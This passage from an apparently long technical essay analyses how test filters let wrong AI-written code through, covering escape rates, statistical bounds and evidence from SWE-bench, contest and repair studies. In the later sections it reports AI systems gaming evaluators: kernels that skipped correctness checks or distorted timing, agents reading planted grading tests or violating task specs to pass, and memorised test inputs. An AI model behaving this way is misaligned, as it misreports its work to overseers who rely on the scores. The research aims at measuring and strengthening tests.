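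The worked table in the first section assumed the false positive rate would stay at 10% when the generator improved, which was too optimistic on Iyengar's evidence. Upgrading the generator will usually still lower the escape rate, but by less than the old false positive rate would predict, so a team should measure the filter again after every upgrade.

Filters that give scores are easier to adjust than test suites that only pass or fail programs, because their cut-offs can be reset. Iyengar tested 19 reward models (models trained to rate answers) on wrong answers from a small and a large Llama model. At a fixed cut-off, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the large model's wrong answers. After Iyengar reset the cut-offs so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would give.

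### Filters that give scores

Raising the cut-off on a scored filter lowers α, but it usually lowers β too. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how far stricter cut-offs can help. They consider one question at a time and assume that every answer is either right or wrong. Accuracy then depends only on the base rate and the filter's ROC curve, which plots β against α for every cut-off.

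At very strict cut-offs, accuracy depends on whether β/α keeps rising. If it levels off at 100, a generator with a base rate of 0.1% can't exceed about 9% accuracy, however many candidates it produces and however strict the cut-off. Dorner and colleagues also proved that this limit cannot be inferred from results at small budgets. Two filters can perform identically at every budget tried, yet at larger budgets one can rise to perfect accuracy while the other falls to zero. If the ROC curve is concave, a stricter cut-off never lowers accuracy, so the second filter can at worst stop improving. Experiments with Qwen and Llama models on maths questions matched the theory.

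Iyengar did forecast results accurately from small labelled pilots when the filter was a pass-or-fail test. On programming-contest problems, the forecasts were off by about 2 percentage points on average for budgets of up to 8,192 samples. Such a test has a single α and β for each task, which a pilot can estimate. With a scored filter, a larger budget usually means relying on outputs that score higher than any in the pilot. Iyengar's method did worse in that setting, and was less accurate than simple curve-fitting at forecasting the result of choosing the top-scoring software fix.

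Choosing the top-scoring candidate can become less accurate as the number of candidates grows. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the choice by comparing the best-scoring correct answer with the best-scoring wrong one. If scores follow bell curves, and correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, a correct answer usually has the top score when there are few candidates, but an unusual wrong answer is likely to have it when there are many. For example, if correct answers score 3 points higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones, the best wrong answer draws level with the best correct one at about 90 candidates. Beyond that, accuracy falls towards zero. The analysis assumes independent candidates and continuous scores, and the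 crossover point is only a rough approximation.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, add a limit on how far the selected answers may depart from what the generator normally produces. As they relax this limit, the gap between the selected answers and the best attainable ones first grows, then may shrink if β is far enough above α, and finally levels off. For plain resampling, it levels off at the escape rate from the Bayes formula. Their theory also treats one question at a time and assumes a definite set of correct answers.

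False negatives matter more when the filter acts on unfinished work, because a generator can replace a finished program that was wrongly rejected but cannot easily recover from a search that has dropped every good path. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used scoring models to decide which half-finished maths solutions two 7-billion-parameter models should continue. On the MATH benchmark with one type of scorer, this guided search beat plain resampling when each method produced one solution, but plain resampling overtook it at 4 solutions and was about 20 percentage points ahead at 32. A method succeeded if at least one of its finished solutions was correct, so a pipeline would still need to pick out the correct one. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with this scorer, depending on the model and benchmark, the scorer had at some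 step discarded every path that could have led to the right answer.

### What 300 passed tests show

The calculations so far took α as given. For tests on random inputs, α depends on how often a wrong program fails, so these tests catch programs that fail often but miss many that fail rarely. If a program fails on a share *f* of the inputs it will receive in use, it passes *n* random tests with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 300 tests, a program that fails on 10% of inputs almost never passes, one that fails on 1% passes about 5% of the time, and one that fails on 0.1% passes 74% of the time.

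If a program has passed 300 random tests, its failure rate is probably below 1%, because a program with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Statisticians call the general version the *rule of three*: after *n* passed tests, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3.

The 95% describes the method, which will pass a program with a failure rate of 1% or more at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular program's failure rate is below 1%. That probability depends on how many bad programs the generator produces, as in the Bayes formula.

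The rule has three conditions:

- The program was fixed before anyone ran the tests.
- The test inputs are a random sample of the inputs it will meet in use.
- Whoever or whatever judges the results judges them correctly.

Most test suites don't meet the second condition because programmers choose the inputs by hand. Hand-picked tests can be better at finding bugs, but they give no such bound. Even a large random sample can miss a single input that matters. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a trial on 20 maths problems in which a checker tried answers at sampled points. The checker wrongly passed three, and each time the sample lacked the case that would have exposed the error.

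### Choosing among a thousand candidates

A generate-and-filter pipeline breaks the first condition when it tests many programs and keeps one that passes. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 programs, and each fails on 2% of inputs. Each has only a 0.23% chance of passing all 300 random tests, but on average 2.3 of the 1,000 will pass. The pipeline would probably find one that passes, and the rule of three would wrongly put its failure rate below 1%.

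The correction is to allow for all the chances to be fooled. With *m* candidates, the probability that at least one program with a failure rate of *f* or more passes every test is at most *m*(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives a bound of roughly

ln(*m*/0.05) / *n*.

| Candidates tested on the same 300 inputs | Bound on the chosen program's failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.8% |
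| 1,000 | 3.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6% |

The bound grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. It is also conservative, because if many of the 1,000 programs are near copies, there are fewer independent chances for a wrong program to pass. With very few tests, the bound is uninformative. For AlphaCode's million programs and average of 1.5 example tests, the formula gives more than 100%.

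Suppose the pipeline chooses one program and then tests it on 300 held-out random inputs, meaning new inputs that played no part in the choice. If the program passes every test, the upper bound on its failure rate is again 1%. If it fails and the team tries nine more candidates on the same inputs, the bound rises to 1.8%.

The correction works only if the test results don't influence how the candidates are written. In StrongDM's factory, agents kept changing a program until the scenarios passed. When the failures guide the next version, counting the versions is not enough, because the generator can fit the program to those particular tests.

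### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Under the rule of three, demonstrating a tenfold lower failure rate takes ten times as many tests, so a bound of one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure. Aircraft controls and other life-critical software need much lower failure rates than that.

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long such testing would take. It considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would have to run for about 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or more than 1.1 million years, to fail once. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. For 95% confidence, the rule of three requires about three times as much testing, with no failures.

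They also considered a shortcut, in which engineers fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Using data from six programs, they estimated that finding the last bug before reaching the target failure rate would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even if the trend continued perfectly. Building several versions and combining their outputs by vote did not solve the problem either, because nobody could show by experiment that the versions would fail independently at such low rates.

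Much of the difficulty comes from how often these systems act. A flight controller may process ten inputs a second, so each decision has to be extremely reliable. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time would fall to about 1.3 years. Some AI-written programs may be closer to this case because they run rarely and computers can test them quickly. But a machine also has to check whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking often takes much longer than running the program.

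*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini (1993) on the same limit for software that needs ultra-high dependability. It also notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but acknowledges that such tests can almost never demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

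Suppose an engineer initially considers all failure rates equally plausible for a system, then watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only one half. The chance is about 99% for another 10 hours and about 1% for another 100,000 hours.

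## What changes when outputs are optimised against the filter

A filter's false positive rate is an average over the wrong candidates it has been tested on, and some wrong candidates are much easier to catch than others. *Veritas* (2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. On 33 of its tasks, the automated check rejected a run in which the agent did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss. The checks on these tasks caught only 53% of near-misses on average. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the official tests also rejected every do-nothing run but accepted 44 of 133 candidates that the researchers had derived from reference solutions.

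Measuring the false positive rate on those 33 tasks with do-nothing runs would have given a result of zero. Optimising outputs against a filter causes the same kind of mismatch, because it replaces wrong candidates that the filter rejects with wrong ones that it accepts. A pipeline can do this by picking among independent candidates, revising a candidate after a failed check, or training the generator on the filter's verdicts.

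### Picking and revising

When a pipeline picks among independent candidates, the filter's false positive rate is still accurate for each candidate, but it understates the risk for each task. If a filter accepts 1% of wrong candidates, and a hard task yields 100 candidates, all wrong, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

Long and Rinard saw a related effect in two older program-repair tools, according to Wu and colleagues. Plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Searching a larger space of patches led to fewer correct repairs when a tool stopped at an early plausible patch.

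During revision, the generator receives the results of the failed checks and edits the output until they pass. It may fix the underlying fault or change only the behaviour that the checks cover, and the output passes either way. A wrong output that fails on the first attempt can therefore pass on the fifth, so measuring only first attempts underestimates how often wrong outputs pass.

Evolutionary search both selects outputs and revises them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a search system that keeps a population of programs, scores each one, and has a language model write variations on those that score well. If a program scores well because of a flaw in the scoring, its variations can exploit the same flaw.

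### Revising patches on 449 tasks

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a model revises patches to pass a test. They used TDD-Bench Verified, a set of 449 reported problems in open-source Python projects. Its creators started from the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, and dropped those whose tests covered none of the relevant code or did not both fail before the official fix and pass after it (*Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection*, 2025).

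Bug reports rarely come with a test, so the researchers had one system write a patch for each task and another write a test from the bug report. Both systems used the same language model. The tests that the project's developers had written for the fix stayed hidden. If a patch failed the generated test, the model received the test, the error logs and the relevant code, and changed either the patch or the test, for up to 15 rounds.

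| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the generated test without revision | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Passed the generated test only after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| Passed in total | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

The percentages are escape rates, with hidden tests used as a proxy for correctness. Only rejected patches were revised, so revision added to the accepted patches without changing those already accepted. With Claude, 229 patches were accepted originally, of which 50 failed the hidden tests. Revision added 22 more, of which 14 failed. The overall escape rate rose by less than four percentage points, but accepted patches that had needed revision were almost three times as likely to be wrong as those that hadn't.

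Some of that difference probably comes from task difficulty. Patches that failed at first tended to be for harder problems, and the previous section showed that extra attempts on hard problems produce more wrong outputs even without feedback. To isolate the effect of revision, the researchers would have needed to resample the same tasks without showing the model any results.

Revision also achieved less than the table suggests, with a net gain of five correct patches from 220 tasks. Eight revised Claude patches passed the hidden tests, but one of them had already passed before revision, and two other patches that had passed before revision failed afterwards.

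One task shows how a revised patch can fit a test too closely. Django, a web framework, was displaying stored JSON data in Python's notation instead of JSON's. The generated test checked one simple value, and the revised patch displayed it correctly. But for data that JSON cannot represent, the patch returned an empty-value placeholder instead of the data itself, which the hidden test required.

Ahmed and colleagues then hid the generated test from the model and told it only whether its patch had passed. Fewer patches passed, and of those that did, 8 of 14 with Claude and 11 of 16 with GPT-4o still failed the hidden tests. These numbers are too small to show whether hiding the generated test helped. In another run, the model could see the developers' own test. Of the patches that passed it, only 13 of 223 with Claude and 22 of 194 with GPT-4o failed the project's older tests. But a new bug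 report seldom comes with such a test.

### When passing outputs become training examples

In reinforcement learning for code, a model writes several programs for each problem, a filter scores them, and training makes the programs with above-average scores more likely. A wrong program that passes gets the same score as a correct one.

A wrong program that passes the filter can have a much larger effect on the model when the problem is hard. Suppose the model writes 16 programs for each problem, a pass scores 1, a failure scores −1, and training compares each score with the average for that problem. On an easy problem where 15 programs pass, each of them is 0.125 above average. On a hard problem where only one program passes, and it is wrong, that program is 1.875 above average, so it gets 15 times the weight.

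Training can also raise the false positive rate even if the filter doesn't change. Suppose training makes every passing output more common by the same factor, until 90% of outputs pass.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 20% | 85.7% |
| Wrong and accepted | 1% | 4.3% |
| Wrong and rejected | 79% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 1 of 80 = 1.25% | 4.3 of 14.3 = 30% |
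| Escape rate | 1 of 21 = 5% | 4.3 of 90 = 5% |

In this example the training is worthwhile, because the model produces far more correct outputs and the escape rate doesn't change. Suppose that on a harder task, only 0.1% of outputs are correct at the start and 1% are wrong but accepted. The same training would produce a model whose outputs are 8% correct and 82% wrong but accepted.

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, had to deal with weak tests when they trained models to write fast programs. They began with the contest problems that Li and colleagues had assembled for AlphaCode. Li and colleagues had already added tests and removed poorly tested problems, which cut the escape rate (the share of wrong programs among those that passed) from 62% to 4%. Chambon and colleagues instead measured the false positive rate, using human contestants'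 programs that the dataset labels as wrong.

To strengthen the tests, they had a language model write programs that generate new inputs, and used the answers that correct human solutions agreed on as the expected outputs. This produced new tests for 257 of a random sample of 300 problems.

| Across the 257 problems | Original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean false positive rate | 8.27% | 2.11% |
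| Median false positive rate | 0.60% | 0% |
| Problems with a rate above 5% | 81 | 27 |
| Mean share of correct solutions accepted | 99.99% | 89.98% |

The median was far below the mean because the weak tests were concentrated in a minority of problems. On one problem, 62% of 1,753 wrong programs passed the original tests, and 7% passed after the team added more. The added tests also rejected some "correct" solutions, as the last row shows. Some of these solutions had real bugs, but some of the new tests were too slow or broke the problem's own rules. The table describes the tests before the team removed suspect ones and dropped problems on which more than 5% of the wrong programs still passed.

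Training with better tests produced a modestly better model. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, solved 43.5% of the evaluation problems in one attempt after training with the original tests and 46.9% after training with the enlarged set. The enlarged set also included speed tests, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the lower false positive rate.

The 2.11% figure also applies to mistakes made by people, and a model in training may make different ones. The model has many chances to find a mistake that passes. In the main runs, it was given each problem about 30 times and wrote 16 programs each time, or nearly 500 per problem.

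### Searches that found faults in their evaluators

Many of the documented cases of search exploiting an evaluator involve *GPU kernels*, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. Developers score kernels by speed, and the easiest way to make one faster is to skip some of the calculations.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used evolutionary search to write kernels. It claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Outside analysts could not verify the claim. The company then admitted that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

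Sakana's researchers later examined KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing tasks. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes kernels that passed the benchmark's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The researchers' new system averaged a 3.13-fold speedup on 200 tasks, but only 1.49-fold after they excluded tasks with known flaws. The two averages cover different tasks, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much of the speedup was fake.

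Reinforcement learning exposed another fault in the same benchmark. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes an apparent 18-fold speedup that came entirely from distorting the time measurement. The researchers warned that finding such behaviour often takes careful human inspection, which a pipeline without human review lacks.

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists common shortcuts and describes changes that made the benchmark's tests more robust. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines a further weakness in the standard tests, which used only inputs between 0 and 1. One task was to replace every negative number with zero. Because the tests included no negative numbers, a kernel by GPT-5.5 could pass by returning its input unchanged, and it scored a 374-fold speedup. Each model wrote five kernels for each problem, and the evaluation kept the fastest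 one that passed, so a passing kernel that skipped the work would nearly always be chosen over one that did it.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that runtime checks and a language-model reviewer flagged and rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5% of everything the agents submitted. The most common problem, in 259 kernels, was calculating with less numerical precision than the task required. The count leaves out any exploits that the checks missed.

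### How often agents take shortcuts

Outside kernel writing, the measured rate of shortcuts varies greatly with what researchers count as one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) counts opening a folder that holds the reference solution and the grading tests. It includes such a folder in each of 89 command-line tasks and automatically records every access.

| Share of tasks in which the agent opened the files | No warning | General warning against unintended shortcuts |
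|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% |

When the instructions banned reading the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 16.3% of tasks. These rates cover only shortcuts that the researchers planted. They are not escape rates, because an agent can read the tests and still do the task properly. The rates without a warning are also hard to interpret, since an agent might reasonably assume that it may use any files it finds. In its final report on one such run, Claude Opus 5 disclosed that it had read the tests, and it offered to redo the task without them.

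Roth and colleagues also ran four models on two other benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the task description, so a program can pass only by violating the description. All four models did this on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. EvilGenie measures similar behaviour, but no model showed it on more than 2% of tasks. GLM-5.2 took the most shortcuts with the planted folders and the fewest on ImpossibleBench. A rate from any one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave in a particular pipeline.

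### What held-out tests restore

A held-out test can measure the escape rate after optimisation, because it had no influence on the output. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used such tests on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser to an operating-system kernel. Agents could run visible tests, each of which checked a single feature. The held-out tests combined features that the specification required. For example, the visible tests for a database checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test could do both in one query.

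All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs did much worse on the held-out ones. One supposed compiler, for example, was a 2,900-line program that had memorised the test inputs. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution was under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. Giving agents more rounds of search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

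Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. That use of the term is too broad, because ordinary bugs can also stop features from working together. For someone deciding whether to deploy the program, the cause matters less than the fact that the visible tests missed the failure.

Held-out tests are most useful when they differ in kind from the visible ones. Zhang and colleagues added negative, larger and smaller inputs, which exposed faults on 11.6% of problems. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, slower than PyTorch, but mostly because the kernels were compared with a faster PyTorch setting. Hiding a test is not enough to make it independent. Wu and colleagues point out that if the same model writes the test and the patch, both may contain the same misreading of the task.

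Applying extra tests to finished candidates can only shrink the set that is accepted, but rerunning the search with those tests included may produce new candidates that fit the larger set of tests just as narrowly. Zhang and colleagues tested kernels that models had written without seeing results from the hidden inputs, so their figures don't measure how well the same inputs would work inside a revision loop.

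### How repeated use wears tests out

A held-out test loses some of its value each time its result influences the next version of an output, as happens with StrongDM's hidden scenarios. The more each result reveals, the faster the test loses value.

The previous section's bound on the failure rate, ln(*m*/0.05) / *n*, used *m* for the number of candidates tested on the same *n* random inputs. The bound still holds here if *m* includes every version that the generator could have written in response to any possible results. For example, if a generator revises a program until it passes all 300 tests, and the tenth version does, *m* must include those ten versions and any others the generator could have written if the results had been different.

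| Feedback after each failure | Versions to count | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the version failed | 10 | 1.8% |
| How many tests failed | about 300<sup>9</sup> | 18% |
| Which tests failed | about 2<sup>2,700</sup> | no useful bound |

In the first row, the generator reaches the tenth version only after nine plain failures, so it could have followed only one path. In the other rows, different results could have led to different revisions, so the number of possible paths multiplies with each round. These are worst-case bounds, and the program may be much better than they suggest.

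Fresh tests avoid most of this problem. If the team draws 300 new random inputs for each version, the bound is 1.8% again even when the generator has access to every past result, because the team draws the inputs only after the generator has produced that version. Testing ten versions then takes 3,000 inputs instead of 300, along with a reliable way to judge the answers.

The calculation assumes that the inputs represent real use. If a test covers too little, keeping it secret and using fresh inputs can't make up for that. This may be why so many of Ahmed and colleagues' revised patches were wrong even when the model received only a pass or fail result.

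Held-out tests also become less reliable when developers use them to compare models or prompts, say ten of them, and keep the best, even if no model receives a result. Developers can limit the damage by saving one set of tests for a single final check, then moving it to the visible tests and writing a replacement. The replacement needs checking, since the tests that Chambon and colleagues added initially rejected about a tenth of the solutions labelled correct.

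## Wrong code that passed its tests

Researchers need a stricter check than the filter to measure an escape rate. They run more tests on the programs that the filter accepted, compare the programs' behaviour with a known good version, or have people read the code. These checks can also be wrong, so every measured rate depends on the check as well as the filter. Researchers first measured escape rates in automatic program repair, which used generate-and-filter pipelines years before language models could write useful code.

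### Program repair before language models

GenProg, one of the best-known early repair systems, took a faulty program and its test suite, edited the code by evolutionary search, and accepted a patch once every test passed. Its creators reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind that figure.

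| | Patches | Bugs with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as fixes | 414 | 55 |
| Passed every test when the tests ran properly | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

Most of the reported fixes were ruled out at the first step because the software that ran the tests was faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked that the program exited without reporting an error but didn't check its output. For PHP, the script that judged each patch was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of the language. A patch could therefore break PHP so badly that the script crashed, and GenProg counted some crashes as passes.

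Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 only removed functionality, for example by deleting a block of code or returning early. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature and no other test depended on it, so removing the feature made every test pass. One such patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files, and another reopened a known security hole. To see how little the search had contributed, Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3.

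They also repaired the test software, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced no patches. Better tests ruled out the wrong patches but did not lead GenProg to correct ones, probably because its search rarely included any. A later system could reach correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could reach only 3 of those patches.

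Wu and colleagues describe a larger collection with a similar escape rate. It contains 1,988 plausible patches from PraPR, another automatic repair tool. Researchers labelled 83 correct and 1,905 wrong, an escape rate of 96%. This rate is calculated per patch, so a bug with many wrong patches affects it more than a bug with one. Researchers also used the collection to test nine methods for spotting wrong patches, and those that relied on similarity or machine learning did worse than they had on earlier collections.

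Labels like these contain errors too. In a different set, extra tests raised doubts about 16 of 257 patches that researchers had labelled as correct. Inspection showed that ten of those 16 labels were wrong and the other six were right.

### Programming contests

Contest programs are easier to judge because contest sites have their own extensive tests. When Li and colleagues built AlphaCode, they checked the tests in three collections of programming problems. From each collection, they took 50 problems that their 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and examined one passing program per problem by hand.

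| Collection | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, before improvements | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, as released | 204 | 4% | 46% |

The 4% is 2 programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. The last column matters as much, because contests set time limits and 21 of the 50 programs gave the right answers too slowly to meet them. If the specification includes the time limit, almost half of the programs that passed the improved tests should have failed.

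Random inputs are particularly bad at exposing slow programs. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every point in a branching tree to its root. A naive program that walks each path separately is quick on a random tree because the paths are short. If the tree is one long chain, the number of steps grows with the square of its length, so a test has to include such a chain to catch the program.

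Their method therefore has a language model describe wrong approaches a contestant might try, then write code that generates inputs meant to make them fail. The expected answers come from human solutions that agree with each other. To evaluate the resulting tests, called HardTests, He and colleagues had several models write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems. They got the true verdicts from contest sites or official tests, which also fail slow programs. The table gives escape rates for a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and for GPT-4o.

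| Difficulty | Qwen 7B, CodeContests tests | Qwen 7B, HardTests | GPT-4o, CodeContests tests | GPT-4o, HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 7% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 36% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 61% | 29% | 13% | 6% |
| 4 and above | 89% | 44% | 42% | 18% |
| Average of the four rows | 48% | 21% | 15% | 7% |

The team had to recreate the CodeContests tests for many of the problems by following the published method. With those tests, the average escape rate was three times as high for the small model as for GPT-4o, and it rose steeply with difficulty for both models. The 48% also shows that AlphaCode's 4% is a poor guide to other uses of similar tests. AlphaCode's 46%, which includes slow programs, is a closer comparison.

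HardTests also accepted more of the correct programs, on average 96% of GPT-4o's compared with 89% for the CodeContests tests. Stricter tests often accept fewer, but the CodeContests tests were prone to rejecting correct programs because Li and colleagues had made most of them by randomly altering existing inputs. This can break a problem's rules, for example by adding a loop to a network that should have none. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked 1.18 million of these generated tests and found only 67% valid.

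They then ran 1.72 million human submissions, with known verdicts, on 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the original tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions, because some inputs were invalid and because many problems have several right answers but the tests accepted only one. But in Chambon and colleagues' sample, the same tests accepted almost every correct solution. The gap is far too large to be chance, and probably comes from how the two teams selected the problems and ran the tests.

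Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced the tests with new ones made by two language-model agents. One agent writes code that generates inputs, and the other writes code that checks them against the problem's rules. The number of tests per problem stayed about the same, but nearly twice as many problems had tests that accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones.

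These tests still miss a fair number of errors. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports false positive rates of 18.5% for the original CodeContests tests, 10.7% for the largest CodeContests+ set and 9.1% for its own set, which also rejects 10.6% of correct programs. Chambon and colleagues found an average of 8.3% for the original tests. The false positive rate of a single collection of tests therefore depends heavily on which problems and wrong programs researchers use to measure it.

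### Coding agents and SWE-bench

Contest problems are short and self-contained, whereas SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task benchmark from the previous section, gives an agent a real bug report and the project's code from before the fix. The official check then runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the bug.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) also ran the developers' other tests on 877 accepted patches from three agents, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed at least one. This weakness is easy to fix because the tests already exist and only need to be run.

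Next they built PatchDiff, which has a language model write tests that expose differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the developers' fix. It found differences for 260 of the 877 patches, including 215 that had passed all the developers' tests. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. In many cases nobody had written down what the program should do with the input.

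Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else. In SymPy, a mathematics library, ordinary points triggered an error about imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. An agent fixed this by skipping the coordinate check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted points with imaginary coordinates. GenProg had often done something similar, deleting a check that misfired.

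The study estimates that 11% of accepted patches were wrong. The estimate comes from applying the 22-in-77 share to the 260 suspicious patches and adding the 23 others that failed the developers' tests. It counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. If all of them were, the same calculation would give about 31%, so most of the uncertainty comes from unclear specifications rather than sample size.

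*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more aggressive method on more patches. A language model first writes tests for parts of the changed code that no test has reached. It then writes wrong versions of the developers' fix that still pass the tests, and adds tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

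The researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by kind of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. Most of the rest mishandled types or boundary values. In one Django task, 25 patches passed on a database password without converting it to text. The original test used a text password, and the new one used other types. The researchers' summary of the request doesn't mention non-text passwords, so a cautious reviewer might have called some of these patches undecided.

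The choice of judge can change the result greatly. UTBoost, an earlier method that also has a language model write extra tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or 1%. Its overall count of 345 wrongly accepted patches, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites, is therefore better read as a minimum. By contrast, *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) reports that a manual review in 2024 found 31.1% of GPT-4's successful SWE-bench patches suspicious because the tests were inadequate.

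The SWE-ABS results also allow a rough estimate of the false positive rate, the share of wrong patches that the original tests accepted. If the strengthened tests were always right and the original tests rejected no correct patches, the leading agent produced wrong patches for 37.8% of tasks. The original tests accepted wrong patches for 16.6% of tasks, or about 44% of the agent's wrong patches. The average rate for all 30 agents was about 36%.

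Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. SWE-bench Pro involves larger code changes and more programming languages than SWE-bench Verified. On 150 of its tasks, strengthened tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Projects without a test for the change

Every SWE-bench task has at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it, but ordinary projects often fix bugs without adding one. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), Chong, Ahmed and colleagues had three models reproduce 212 small changes to eight open-source projects written in C. They ran each project's own tests where they could, and two reviewers then inspected all the code.

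GPT-4o produced 75 patches for FFmpeg, a widely used video and audio tool. The tests could be run on 56 of them, and all 56 passed. But the reviewers judged only 10 of the 75 correct, so at least 46 of the 56 passing patches (82%) were wrong. In eight of the 75 cases, the model had returned the code unchanged, which would pass if the tests didn't cover the bug.

Across the seven projects with tests, 124 of GPT-4o's patches passed and the reviewers judged at most 60 of them correct, an escape rate of at least 52%. GPT-4o is an old model, and it had one attempt at each change with no chance to revise, so the result is more useful as evidence about the filter. When no test exercises the changed behaviour, passing is almost no evidence that the change works, whichever model wrote it.

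### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of AI-written code reviewed by maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, or *merges*. METR recruited four maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Five models wrote them, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The official tests had passed 265 of the pull requests, and METR used the other 31 to look for good patches that the tests had rejected.

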